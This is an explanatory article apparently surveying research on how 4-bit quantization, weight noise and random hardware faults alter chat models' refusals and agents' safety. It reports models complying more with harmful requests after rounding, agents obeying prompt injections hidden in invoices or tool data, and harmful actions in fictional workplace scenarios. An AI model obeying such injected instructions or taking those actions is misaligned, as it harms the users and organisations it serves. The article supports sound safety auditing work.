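The connectionists' claim holds best for the damage they had in mind, in which many parts stop producing output or become slightly wrong. Networks with spare capacity then lose ability gradually, especially on short answers that they favor by a wide margin. Bit flips in fixed-point classifiers can also gradually lower average accuracy, over a range that depends on the network and the layer. The claim is least reliable for a single copy of a model in which a few bits have very large effects. At the bit error rate in the 500-trial test, one copy of OPT-125M would probably show almost no change, but it would have about a one-in-twenty chance of collapsing. Among 1,000 copies, we could expect about 52 to collapse, and a slightly higher error rate would add a few more.

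## Does rounding the weights change what a model refuses?

Most people who run a chat model on a laptop or phone use a 4-bit copy. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) notes that a third party often makes the copy with a single command, and that users usually check only its capability. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, so a copy can match the original's test scores and still respond differently to particular requests, including some that the original refused.

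### The same accuracy with different answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit chat models with copies quantized with six schemes, using seven standard tests. Accuracy stayed within about 2 percent of the original, yet up to 13.6 percent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which they call "flips". Flips exclude changes from one wrong option to another, which would add a further 20 to 40 percent on multiple-choice tests.

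The gains nearly match the losses, even though a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a wrong answer to a four-option question has only a one-in-three chance of becoming right if it changes at random. This happens because wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, which are easier to overturn. Dutta and colleagues measured the margin as the gap in probability between the two best options. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama 2 70B was 0.758 when its answer was right and 0.434 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 13.2 percent of the model's wrong answers but only 5.0 percent of its right ones.

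Suppose a model with those rates starts with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Of these, 30 become wrong, and 53 of the 400 wrong answers change. If 40 percent of those 53 become right, which is slightly better than chance, the model gains 21 right answers. Its accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 83 answers are different. Perplexity can hide changes in the same way, because a lower probability for one token can offset a higher one for another.

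*The Vulnerability Window* tested a formula for these reversals on reward models, which score other models' replies. The formula relies on the same ratio as Wang and Bagci's argument about margins. For a margin $m$ and random shifts of typical size $\sigma$, the chance that the decision reverses is

$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A decision with a margin of $\sigma$ has a 16 percent chance of reversing, and one with a margin of $2\sigma$ has a 2.3 percent chance. In all 30 combinations of model and quantization method in *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), at least 88.9 percent of the flips came from margins below $2\sigma$. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) found a similar concentration. The questions on which one model gave its best answer a probability below 0.7 made up 16.3 percent of the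 test but contained 86 to 100 percent of the flips. High confidence was not complete protection, since one 4-bit copy still flipped 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90 percent confident.

According to Kaya, a study of sixteen models by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) found that quantization shrinks margins rather than adding random noise, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. Shrinking every margin by the same proportion would never reverse a decision, because 80 percent of a positive margin is still positive. But it would make decisions with small margins easier for any further disturbance to reverse.

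Two quantities matter for refusals. Churn is the share of prompts on which the rounded copy and the original behave differently, and net shift is the change in the overall refusal rate. If 50 of 1,000 prompts change from refusal to compliance and another 50 change the other way, the churn is 10 percent and the net shift is zero.

### Audits that disagree

Published audits disagree about how quantization affects refusals. In *Q-resafe* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues report that every method they tested made two chat models less safe. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, also found consistent safety losses in English, Korean and Arabic tests. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), 8-bit models stayed as safe as the originals, while 4-bit models tended to be less safe. In an audit of 66 quantized variants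 cited by Kaya, no method was consistently the safest. Prasad and Pal (2026) found that 4-bit quantization made little difference to most models and that some refused more.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest changes. It examined 51 combinations of model and number format. The formats included AWQ and GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round, and seven formats from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. As judged by another language model, the refusal rate changed by up to 57 percentage points in AWQ copies and 51 in GPTQ copies. It changed by at most 3 points in copies that used llama.cpp's Q4_K_M format, which also stores most weights in about 4 bits.

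Kadadekar also looked for copies whose quality score stayed within 2 points of the original's, or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Nine copies qualified, including seven of the 11 made with AWQ or GPTQ. The most extreme was a GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Its score for similarity to reference texts rose 8.5 points, while its refusal rate fell 68 points on the study's direct measure.

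These nine copies are stronger evidence than the study's other main result, that the correlation between quality and safety was positive in some models and negative in others for all 36 pairs of measures. With only six models, the signs would be mixed 97 percent of the time ($1 - 2/2^6$) even if quality and safety were unrelated. The result therefore gives no reason to expect a dependable relationship, but it doesn't show that the relationship really reverses from one model to another.

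In tests by Chen and colleagues, a 4-bit AWQ copy of Llama 2 7B followed more harmful instructions than the original model. Under the same sampling settings, the copy's share was between 4.5 and 17.3 percentage points higher. That increase is substantial, but far smaller than the gap between the 0.3 percent measured for the original and the 42.4 percent measured for the copy. The copy's figure was measured with altered sampling settings, under which the original also followed between 18.2 and 29.8 percent of the instructions.

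The other three methods in that study also train the model further, which can weaken refusals even without rounding. After training on harmless examples with one of these methods, QLoRA, a Llama model followed 42.3 percent of harmful instructions at 4 bits and 41.7 percent at 8 bits. Since 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller than 4-bit ones, the training probably caused most of the damage.

### When the measurement changes too

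Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers recognize a refusal. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) studied eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Their first detector searched the start of each reply for phrases typical of refusals. It missed every refusal that one family of models wrote with a curly apostrophe, and other refusals that came after a long preamble.

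A detector with constant errors would still show the right direction of change. If it catches a share $s$ of refusals and wrongly flags a share $f$ of other replies, a true refusal rate $\pi$ produces a measured rate of

$$m = s\pi + f(1-\pi).$$

With $s = 0.8$ and $f = 0.1$, a true drop of 10 points is measured as a drop of 7. But quantization may also change how a model words its refusals. Suppose the true refusal rate stays at 60 percent, but the detector catches only 75 percent of the quantized copy's refusals instead of 80. The measured rate then falls from 52 to 49 percent, although the model refuses as often as before. This is realistic, because Kadadekar found that copies whose refusal rates fell sharply also began their refusals in more varied ways.

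Abbas and colleagues corrected the detector and used labels from two people to estimate its remaining errors. Across the eight models, the corrected detector recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits. They estimate that 2.6 of those points came from harmful compliance, about 1.0 from harmless replies that were not refusals, and 1.1 from detector error. The estimate assumes that, among replies with the same automatic labels, people would call the same share harmful whatever the number format. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the rise in harmful compliance would vanish, and the human-labeled sample was too small to rule this out.

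The changes also varied between models. Four of the eight models refused significantly fewer harmful requests at 4 bits, by up to 18.5 points, and none refused significantly more. On harmless requests, refusals rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B but fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the same family.

### Is it the rounding, or any change of that size?

Kaya set out to explain why audits disagree. Each model may have its own tendency, so that any small disturbance of the weights would make one model more compliant and another less. Or the effect may depend on the particular rounding errors in a copy.

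The study used Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. In one test, the models received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already in place, to see whether they would continue or stop. In the other, they received 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, which Kaya had kept separate from those used to develop the experiment, and wrote their replies from the start. Each copy answered the same prompts as its original, with greedy decoding, and another language model judged whether the replies did what the prompts asked.

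An 8-bit copy of each model served as a comparison. Its predictions of ordinary text were almost identical to the original's, but only 7 to 35 percent of its replies in the first test matched the original's word for word. The judge's verdict changed on 9.6 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 10.1 percent for Llama and 3.0 percent for Qwen3-4B. Because verdicts changed in both directions, the overall rates shifted by at most 1.2 points, and none of the shifts was statistically significant. A single request that the original refused and the copy answered is therefore very weak evidence that quantization has weakened refusals.

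At 4 bits, churn roughly doubled and two clear shifts appeared:

- In Qwen2.5-3B, the share of replies judged harmful in the first test rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent, or 6.2 points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 9.8). On 68 prompts only the copy's reply was harmful, and on 33 only the original's was.
- In Llama 3.2 3B, compliance in the second test fell from 45.0 to 34.8 percent, or 10.3 points (interval 6.2 to 14.0). On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the copy did.

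Llama shifted significantly in only one of the two tests, and Qwen3-4B did not shift significantly in either. Llama's 4-bit copy complied with fewer harmful requests, but it was probably not better at recognizing harm, because it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple tests.

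### Matched perturbations

To separate the two explanations, Kaya made matched perturbations of the two models that had shifted. If $W$ is a table of original weights and $E$ is the table of rounding errors, the 4-bit copy behaves like $W + E$. A "mirror" version, $W - E$, reverses the sign of every error. Kaya also made three versions with the errors shuffled within small groups of weights, and three with the errors replaced by random noise of the same overall size. Other versions used the real errors, halved or doubled.

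| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: change in harmful replies | Llama 3.2 3B: change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 points | −10.3 points |
| Average of six random versions | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shift averaged close to zero in the random versions, and the mirror appeared to reverse the shift seen with the real rounding. The mirror results were not significant on their own, but they differed clearly from those of the real copies. If each model simply had its own tendency, the random versions and the mirror should have shifted it in the same direction as the real rounding.

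A simple approximation fits this pattern. Let $e_i$ be the error in weight $i$, and $g_i$ the effect on the compliance rate of a small increase in that weight. Then

$$\text{shift} \approx g_1e_1 + g_2e_2 + \dots + g_ne_n.$$

Reversing the sign of every rounding error reverses their combined effect, and halving every error halves it. Shuffling the errors gives a different total each time, which can be positive or negative. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore shift in opposite directions if their weights were rounded by different methods.

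Other methods gave different results. An AWQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 4.8 points, almost as much as the standard copy, but the AWQ copy of Llama hardly shifted. Q4_K_M produced no significant shift in either model, in line with the small changes Kadadekar found for that format. Even so, Q4_K_M changed the verdict on 15.8 percent of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 11.5 percent for Llama.

The half-size error in Llama matters most in practice. It reduced compliance by 5.8 points but raised perplexity on the original model's own replies by only about 0.5 percent, an increase that an ordinary quality check would probably miss.

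The measurements suggest why refusals can change before quality does. The original model already predicts its own replies about as well as possible, so a small change to its weights in any direction makes those predictions only slightly worse. The mirror versions also increased the prediction loss. Doubling the rounding error made this loss about six times as large in both models, and halving it cut the loss to less than a quarter. The change in refusals was closer to proportional, so as the error shrinks, the loss in quality disappears faster than the shift in refusals.

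### How far the result goes

The six random versions of Llama ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more. The real copy's shift was about 1.8 standard deviations below their average, but six versions are too few to tell whether Llama's rounding errors differ from random ones in some important way or the shift was chance. The three shuffled versions averaged a 4.8-point drop in compliance, nearly half the real copy's drop, so part of the effect may depend on which error values occur rather than on which weights receive them. The real shift for Qwen2.5-3B stands out more, at about 2.8 standard deviations from the average.

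Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies rise by both measures, but by 19.4 points (interval 6.0 to 33.4) under the human labels and 6.2 under the judge's. Kaya alone labelled the replies, covering every pair on which the judge had given the original and the copy different verdicts, plus a sample of the other pairs. For Qwen2.5-3B, the pairs with different verdicts account for only 4.4 points of the 19.4-point rise. The other 15 come from scaling up a sample of 50 pairs, in which a single pair can count for as much as 2.8 points. The direction of the shift is well supported, but 19.4 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

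Much of the disagreement concerned replies that reached the 128-token limit just as the model was starting to comply. The judge usually counted a reply as compliant only if it contained harmful content, while Kaya also counted replies that had clearly begun to provide it. Chance-adjusted agreement between the two fell below the study's own threshold for two of the three models. Llama's drop in compliance has no human labels, although a second automatic judge also found a drop, of 7.2 points.

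Kaya's study covers only three small models, from two companies, and can't explain all the results in the other audits. Kadadekar found that refusals in Llama 3.2 3B fell by 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. In Kaya's tests of the same model, AWQ made no significant difference and GPTQ reduced compliance by 5.2 points. Both results could be right, because the prompts, the software that made the copies and the rounding errors all differed. But Kadadekar's data also include drops of more than 50 points, several times larger than any change Kaya saw, even when Kaya doubled the rounding error. Those drops may involve a different kind of failure, possibly a faulty conversion, since Kaya had to discard a GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B that had lost nearly all its ability to predict text.

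Most of the significant changes in these audits were decreases in refusal. The choice of prompts may contribute to this. In the tests by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B already refused 99.8 percent of blunt harmful requests, so its refusal rate had almost no room to rise. In Kaya's second test, Llama started out complying 45 percent of the time, so its refusal rate could move in either direction.

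Kaya also looked inside the models for an explanation. Earlier research had found that refusals in these models depend largely on a single direction in their activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of the activation values. The further a prompt pushes the activations along this direction, the more likely the model is to refuse. In the 4-bit copies, the activations shifted as predicted, away from refusal in Qwen2.5-3B and towards it in Llama. But in several versions of Qwen2.5-3B they shifted almost as far without the model becoming more compliant. Kadadekar similarly found that the direction itself barely changed in any quantized copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals.

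### Repairing a quantized model

Several groups have tried to restore refusals that quantization weakened. Chen and colleagues' Q-resafe method gives the same prompts to the original model and the quantized copy, then trains the copy to prefer the original's replies to its own, so nobody has to label replies by hand. To save time and preserve the copy's other abilities, the method updates only the weights that seem most important for safety. It scores each weight by multiplying the weight's value by its gradient, which measures how strongly the model's loss responds to changes in that weight.

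In one 4-bit copy of Llama 2 7B, updating the top 60 percent of weights cut the share of harmful instructions followed from 42.2 to 1.8 percent. Updating all of them cut it to 1.6 percent, and updating only the top fifth cut it to 13.9 percent. The "safety-critical" weights are therefore a majority of the model. Training took 1.2 GPU hours instead of 2.1, and scores for general usefulness did not fall. The starting rate almost matches the QLoRA copy's, so this result is probably better evidence about repairing damage from further training than from rounding.

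For AWQ, which involves no further training, Chen and colleagues instead kept the important weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest. The repaired copy followed harmful instructions about as often as the original, with differences of at most 1.3 points across six sampling settings, but it needs more memory than a fully 4-bit copy. Al Hakim and colleagues also propose protecting critical weights. *Q-realign* (2026) and *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) make the repair part of quantization.

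A low rate of harmful compliance isn't enough to show that a repair has worked, since a model that refused every request would never comply with a harmful one. If the aim is to restore the original model's behaviour, the repaired copy should also answer the harmless requests that the original answered.

### Can a quality check stand in for a safety check?

There is strong evidence against relying on quality scores to detect changes in refusal. Kadadekar found copies that refused much less often even though their quality was stable, and Kaya found a shift in refusals with almost no change in how well the model predicted text. A poor quality score isn't a reliable warning either. The 4-bit format MXFP4 damaged Qwen2.5-3B's predictions more than any other usable format but didn't make the model significantly more likely to continue harmful replies. However, Kaya measured quality only by prediction,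 so a broader set of ability tests might be more reliable.

Rounding to 8 bits reduces the risk of changing what a model refuses but doesn't always remove it. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction for multiple tests. But in the study by Abbas and colleagues, 8-bit quantization made one model, SmolLM2-1.7B, refuse about 10 percentage points more often. Their 8-bit method rounds activations as well as weights, which makes replies depend on how the software groups requests. When they shuffled the order of the prompts, 4 percent of that model's 8-bit replies stayed the same, compared with 92 percent at 16 bits.

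Kadadekar suggests a quick first screen that measures how much the opening words of a model's refusals have changed. It flagged all nine copies that had stable quality but large losses in refusals, plus one borderline case, and rated about half of the 45 quantized copies as low-risk. Kadadekar chose the cutoff using these same 45 copies, so the screen may do worse on new ones.

The more reliable check is to give the original and the copy the same harmful and harmless prompts and compare their refusal rates. This takes a fairly large test. If the behaviour changes on a share $c$ of $n$ prompts, the 95 percent margin of error for a small net shift is about

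$$1.96\sqrt{c/n}.$$

Qwen2.5-3B had churn of 18 percent. At that rate, 562 prompts give a margin of error of 3.5 points, which is just small enough to detect a shift of 6.2 points. With 100 prompts, the margin would be 8.3 points, and the same shift could easily be mistaken for noise.

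## Can a random fault change a model's refusals or goals?

Rounding a model's weights can change its refusals, but it alters nearly every weight, while a random hardware fault may corrupt only one. If a model damaged by such a fault does something harmful, the cause could be general damage, a weakened safeguard or a new goal, and each explanation needs different evidence.

### Three explanations for a harmful action

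Suppose an agent (a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks) pays a company's bills, and after a fault it pays $500 instead of $50. The most likely explanation is that the fault damaged the model generally, so it now makes more mistakes of every kind, including some that cost money. If so, harmless mistakes should have increased along with harmful ones.

Suppose instead that the damaged agent still pays bills correctly but obeys an instruction hidden in an invoice to send money elsewhere. The intact agent ignored such instructions, so this is a weakened safeguard in a working model. To establish this, a researcher has to show that the model kept its abilities, still handles harmless requests normally, and obeys harmful ones more often than the intact model does over repeated runs. Repeated runs are necessary because refusals vary even without a fault. *The Instability of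 Safety* (2025) describes inconsistent refusals when the only change is to the random seed or the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token.

A new goal would appear as a pattern in the agent's behaviour. For example, the agent might divert money to the same account while paying bills, running payroll and issuing refunds, without anyone telling it to, and try another route when one was blocked. To find such a pattern, a researcher has to keep the same fault in place across many situations. A single odd payment isn't enough to show a new goal. Obeying an instruction hidden in an invoice isn't enough either, because that goal comes from whoever wrote the invoice.

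### Where refusals hold and where they fail

Most research on this question adds random noise to a model instead of flipping bits. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) as evidence that disturbing a model's activations can reliably weaken its refusals.

For weights, the best-known result comes from Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They moved four chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights away from their trained weights $\theta$ in random directions:

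$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta + \alpha d.$$

The direction $d$ is random, but in each layer it has the same overall size as that layer's weights. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a typical weight therefore changes by about a tenth of the typical weight's size. The researchers tested values of $\alpha$ from −0.5 to 0.5 on 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and searched the replies for phrases typical of refusals.

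All four models kept refusing while their weights stayed close to the trained values. Beyond a certain distance, refusals disappeared almost at once. Peng and colleagues call the region where refusals persist a "safety basin", and found that it was wider in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. The smaller version's scores on three MMLU subjects changed more gradually than its refusals did.

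At some values of $\alpha$, the smaller Llama 2 wrote fluently but no longer refused. At $\alpha = -0.25$, it correctly worked out that a company had spent $12,000 in two years, but it began to answer a request for a tutorial on computer viruses, which the intact model refused. At $\alpha = 0.25$, it refused the virus request but failed to solve the spending problem. At −0.5 and 0.5, it wrote gibberish. These are single replies, but they show that noise can damage either refusals or abilities first.

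The phrase search is crude at the extremes, because gibberish contains no refusal phrases and so counts as compliance. A version of Llama 2 without safety training also sometimes repeated its standing instructions, and the search wrongly counted their wording as a refusal. Peng and colleagues therefore repeated the test with Llama Guard 2, a model that labels replies as safe or unsafe, and again found a basin.

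The abrupt loss of refusals may come partly from the choice of requests. The intact models refused at least 97.5 percent of the blunt requests in AdvBench. If they refused most of them by similarly wide margins, about the same amount of noise would overturn all those refusals. Exam questions have a mixture of wide and narrow margins, so a model would start failing them a few at a time. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that prompts designed to get around refusals often stopped working after a slight change to the weights. Such prompts may succeed only narrowly, so a small change in almost any direction could defeat them.

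*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B, kept an average safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench when every weight received random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003. As with bit flips, the average could include a few copies of the model that had stopped refusing altogether.

### Why noise is an imperfect stand-in for a fault

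In a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, flipping one mantissa bit changes a typical weight by at most half its value, or about 1/8,000 of the layer's norm. Adding noise to every weight at $\alpha = 0.25$ makes a change some 2,000 times larger. A mantissa flip should therefore leave a model deep inside its safety basin, while a flip in the top exponent bit usually moves it far outside, where gibberish is more likely than fluent compliance. So one random flip is unlikely to weaken a safeguard in a model that still works, but it could, because some weights affect the output far more than others.

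The effect of changing a model's weights depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. After Peng and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on ten harmful examples, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 0.2 to 85.2 percent. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing a particular 3 percent of a model's weights destroyed its safety training, while changing a random 3 percent had a negligible effect. Deliberately chosen bit flips can also remove a model's refusals, but this does not show how often random flips would do so.

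### Do refusals fail before abilities?

Liu and colleagues measured refusals and abilities in the same damaged models. They added noise to the weights or activations of Llama 3 8B, or rounded its weights to 4 bits. They measured ability as average accuracy on 11 standard tasks. To measure safety, they gave the model harmful requests and judged its replies with a classifier from the HarmBench safety test, with Llama Guard 3, and by searching for refusal phrases at the start. All figures in the table are percentages.

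| Change to the model | Ability score | Harmful (HarmBench) | Harmful (Llama Guard) | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3 | 21.0 | 18.3 | 22.8 |
| Weight noise, weakest | 64.9 | 14.7 | 11.0 | 16.3 |
| Weight noise, strongest | 59.9 | 16.7 | 22.3 | 28.3 |
| Activation noise, weakest | 65.0 | 14.2 | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| Activation noise, strongest | 51.8 | 23.3 | 62.7 | 56.0 |

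Noise consistently made the model less safe, but it also made it less capable, so general damage could explain much of the change. Under the strongest activation noise, results from the three safety measures conflict too much to show whether it does. More than half of the replies lacked a refusal phrase, yet the HarmBench classifier judged fewer than a quarter of all replies harmful, slightly fewer than at the next lower noise level. Many replies may have been too incoherent to carry out the request, although Llama Guard labelled most replies unsafe.

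Rounding lowered the model's ability by 2.5 points and the weakest weight noise lowered it by 2.9, but rounding raised the harmful rates by about 10 points and the noise by only 3 or 4. This is further evidence that testing with random noise can underestimate the effect of a particular pattern of errors.

In the table, Llama Guard's harmful rate rose from 11.0 to 15.3 and then 22.3 percent as the weight noise grew through three levels, with no sudden edge like the one Peng and colleagues found. The two studies used different requests and scaled the noise differently, and Liu and colleagues may not have added enough weight noise to reach the edge.

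### Training a model to tolerate noise

Liu and colleagues also tried to make refusals more robust. They first gave Llama 3 8B 100 steps of ordinary safety training, then a short second stage that tests the model with slightly altered weights. At each step, the method moves the weights a small distance $\beta$ in a random direction $v$, measures the loss $f$, does the same in the opposite direction, and compares the results:

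$$g = \frac{f(\theta+\beta v)-f(\theta-\beta v)}{2\beta}\,v.$$

The method then adjusts the weights in the direction of $-g$. If the loss is 1.2 on one side and 1.0 on the other, the weights move towards the side with 1.0. Because the loss is measured after the weights are disturbed, training should favour a model that still refuses harmful requests when its weights change slightly. The researchers applied the method only to the layers where noise and rounding had weakened safety most.

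The ordinary training accounted for most of the drop in the HarmBench harmful rate. Under the strongest weight noise, it reduced the rate from 16.7 to 12.0 percent, and the second stage reduced it further to 10.7. With both weights and activations rounded to 4 bits, the rate fell from 25.7 to 14.7 percent after ordinary training and to 12.3 after the second stage. The second stage made one measure slightly worse, raising the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 14.7 to 15.6 percent under the strongest weight noise.

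Extra training time alone does not seem to explain the second stage's benefit. In a separate comparison, 100 ordinary steps followed by ten of the new kind gave lower harmful rates than 110 ordinary steps. The second stage adds only about two and a half minutes to 19 minutes of training. But the ability tests would not show whether the retrained model also refuses more harmless requests.

### Random faults in agents

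Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested this question by running agents 6,814 times on 218 tasks, more than 4,300 times with a fault and more than 2,400 times without one. In each faulty run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The altered weight stayed in place until the run ended, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

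The tasks came from three existing benchmarks. In HomeBench, a model operates devices in a smart home. AgentDojo gives an agent a task that requires several tool calls and places a hostile instruction, called a prompt injection, in the material the agent reads. Agentic Misalignment puts a model in fictional workplace scenarios where it can take a harmful action. The main model was Qwen3.6-27B, and the AgentDojo and Agentic Misalignment tests also used Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B.

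Most faults had little effect on Qwen3.6's performance on HomeBench, where the share of exactly correct answers fell from 75.6 to 71.4 percent. But the model took much more compute to run, because its average output grew from 1,656 to 2,505 tokens. Across the three benchmarks, faults increased Qwen3.6's output by 38.0 percent, and 96.0 percent of the extra tokens came from runs with token storms, in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its limit. The median output rose by only 3.8 to 16.6 percent, depending on the benchmark.

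On AgentDojo, token storms occurred in 11.3 percent of faulty runs with Qwen3.6, 4.8 percent with Granite, and 1.3 percent with Qwen3.8, which is the same size as Qwen3.6. Gibberish usually comes from a flip in the top exponent bit, and two flips in a 16-bit weight have a 12.5 percent chance of hitting that bit. This is close to Qwen3.6's rate, but it can't explain such large differences between models.

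No agent recovered from a token storm, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when the model produces no valid action. That rule also explains why Qwen3.6 took slightly fewer turns when faults were injected.

### Recovering from a bad tool call

Agents sometimes recovered from malformed tool calls, such as a command with a missing or misnamed field. Some detected that the intended change had not happened and sent a corrected command. Others compared the failed command with the tool's description and rewrote it. Both Qwen models completed the task in about a quarter of the runs with a malformed call, and Granite did so in 3.3 percent. An experiment that stopped at the first bad output would have counted these completed runs as failures.

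It is less clear how often faults caused these errors. Rubey and colleagues give rates of 11.0 percent for Qwen3.6, 61.4 percent for Qwen3.8 and 2.3 percent for Granite, but describe them in one place as shares of faulty runs and in another as shares of all tool calls. The Qwen3.8 figure is hard to interpret as a share of runs. If 61.4 percent of runs had a malformed call and 25.9 percent of those recovered, the agent could have completed at most 54.5 percent of its tasks, but its reported success rate under faults was 57.0 percent.

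That success rate was also higher than the 51.0 percent Qwen3.8 achieved without faults, so the model may make many of its malformed calls even when no fault is injected. Without the rate of malformed calls in clean runs, it's impossible to tell how many the faults caused.

Other faults left the commands valid but wrong. The agents misread a number, changed a transaction without justification or reported a problem to the wrong person. Isolated errors of this kind are better explained by general damage than by bad intentions, though they could easily look deliberate.

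### Harmful actions and hidden instructions

The table shows the main safety results. For prompt injections, Rubey and colleagues compared a clean run with a faulty one only if the agent completed the user's task in both and saw the hostile instruction.

| Model | Harmful actions, clean → faulty | Injections obeyed, clean → faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33.3% → 42.2% | 32.7% → 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% → 3.4% | 2.6% → 3.0% |
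| Granite4.1-30B | 5.6% → 4.5% | 51.3% → 49.7% |

A separate classifier judged whether the behaviour in the workplace scenarios was harmful, and its results showed the same pattern. The share it judged harmful rose from 38.9 to 46.7 percent for Qwen3.6, and fell from 11.1 to 6.7 percent for Qwen3.8 and from 5.6 to 4.5 percent for Granite.

The rise for Qwen3.6, the most worrying result in the study, is weak evidence that faults cause harmful actions. Rubey and colleagues report no significance tests, and they call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation. All the clean rates in the workplace scenarios are multiples of 1/18, so they may come from as few as 18 runs per model. In that case, 5.6 percent means one harmful run. If there were 18 clean runs and 90 faulty ones, all independent, the 95 percent interval for the change in Qwen3.6's rate would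 extend from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 33. The difference between 33.3 and 42.2 percent would need around 230 clean runs and as many faulty ones to be statistically significant.

Qwen3.8's success rate on AgentDojo rose six points after random damage. Such damage is unlikely to improve an agent, so the rise was probably due to chance. Changes of similar size elsewhere in the study could be due to chance as well.

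The prompt-injection results are a cleaner test of whether a fault weakens a safeguard, because they exclude runs in which the agent broke down. The rates changed by less than two percentage points in all three models. However, this comparison would also exclude runs in which the agent abandoned the user's task to follow the attacker's instruction, one of the most important failures.

### One fault that weakened a safeguard

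Rubey and colleagues also ran Qwen3.6 on all the AgentDojo tasks with one random fault that had previously caused it to obey an injection. The share of injections it obeyed rose from 31.0 to 43.0 percent, while its task success went from 56.0 to 58.0 percent. In the tasks involving Slack, a workplace messaging program, the share of injections it obeyed rose from 57.0 to 92.0 percent.

This is the best published example of a random hardware-style fault that seems to weaken a safeguard in a working model. The researchers picked the fault because it had already caused a failure, so the result doesn't show how common such faults are. But they replayed it on the full set of tasks, so a chance result on one task cannot account for most of the 12-point rise.

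Ordinary variation might still account for some of the rise. If there were 100 tasks, as the round percentages suggest, the rise would be statistically significant only if the fault changed the outcome on fewer than about 37 of them. For example, 21 changes for the worse and nine for the better would be significant, while 26 and 14 would not. Rubey and colleagues give only the totals, so readers can't check this. The Slack figure is more striking, but Slack is the most affected part of the benchmark, so the figure probably overstates the fault's general effect.

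The replayed fault's effect is compatible with the flat averages. If one fault in 20 raised the injection rate by 12 points and the rest did nothing, the average would rise by only 0.6 points, too little for this study to detect. Some faults may also make a model more resistant to injections, which would offset the harmful ones in the average.

### No evidence yet of a new goal

No published study appears to have found a random fault that gave a trained model a coherent new goal. Rubey and colleagues report that agents took harmful actions and obeyed planted instructions, but not that any agent pursued a new goal across situations.

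Their experiment could easily have missed a model that had developed a goal of its own. Apart from the replayed fault, each faulty run used a newly chosen fault, so no damaged model faced enough different situations for a pattern to emerge. For the replayed fault, they measured whether the agent finished its task and whether it obeyed the attacker, and neither measure would reveal such a goal. The lack of reports is therefore partly due to the absence of suitable tests.

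### The reversed sign at OpenAI

An error during training, by contrast, has made a model pursue the opposite of its intended objective. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes training a 774-million-weight language model to continue stories in ways people liked. People chose the best of four continuations, and training rewarded text they were expected to prefer. A penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from the original GPT-2's language.

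While reorganizing the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, and the model continued to write natural language. OpenAI doesn't give the arithmetic, but the account makes sense if the bug reversed the total score and also reversed the penalty within it. Let $r$ be the reward and $K$ the penalty, and suppose the model can write three kinds of text:

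| Text | $r$ | $K$ | Normal score, $r-K$ | Total reversed, $-(r-K)$ | Penalty reversed too, $-(r+K)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant and natural | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Offensive and natural | −2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −2 | 5 | −7 | 7 | −3 |

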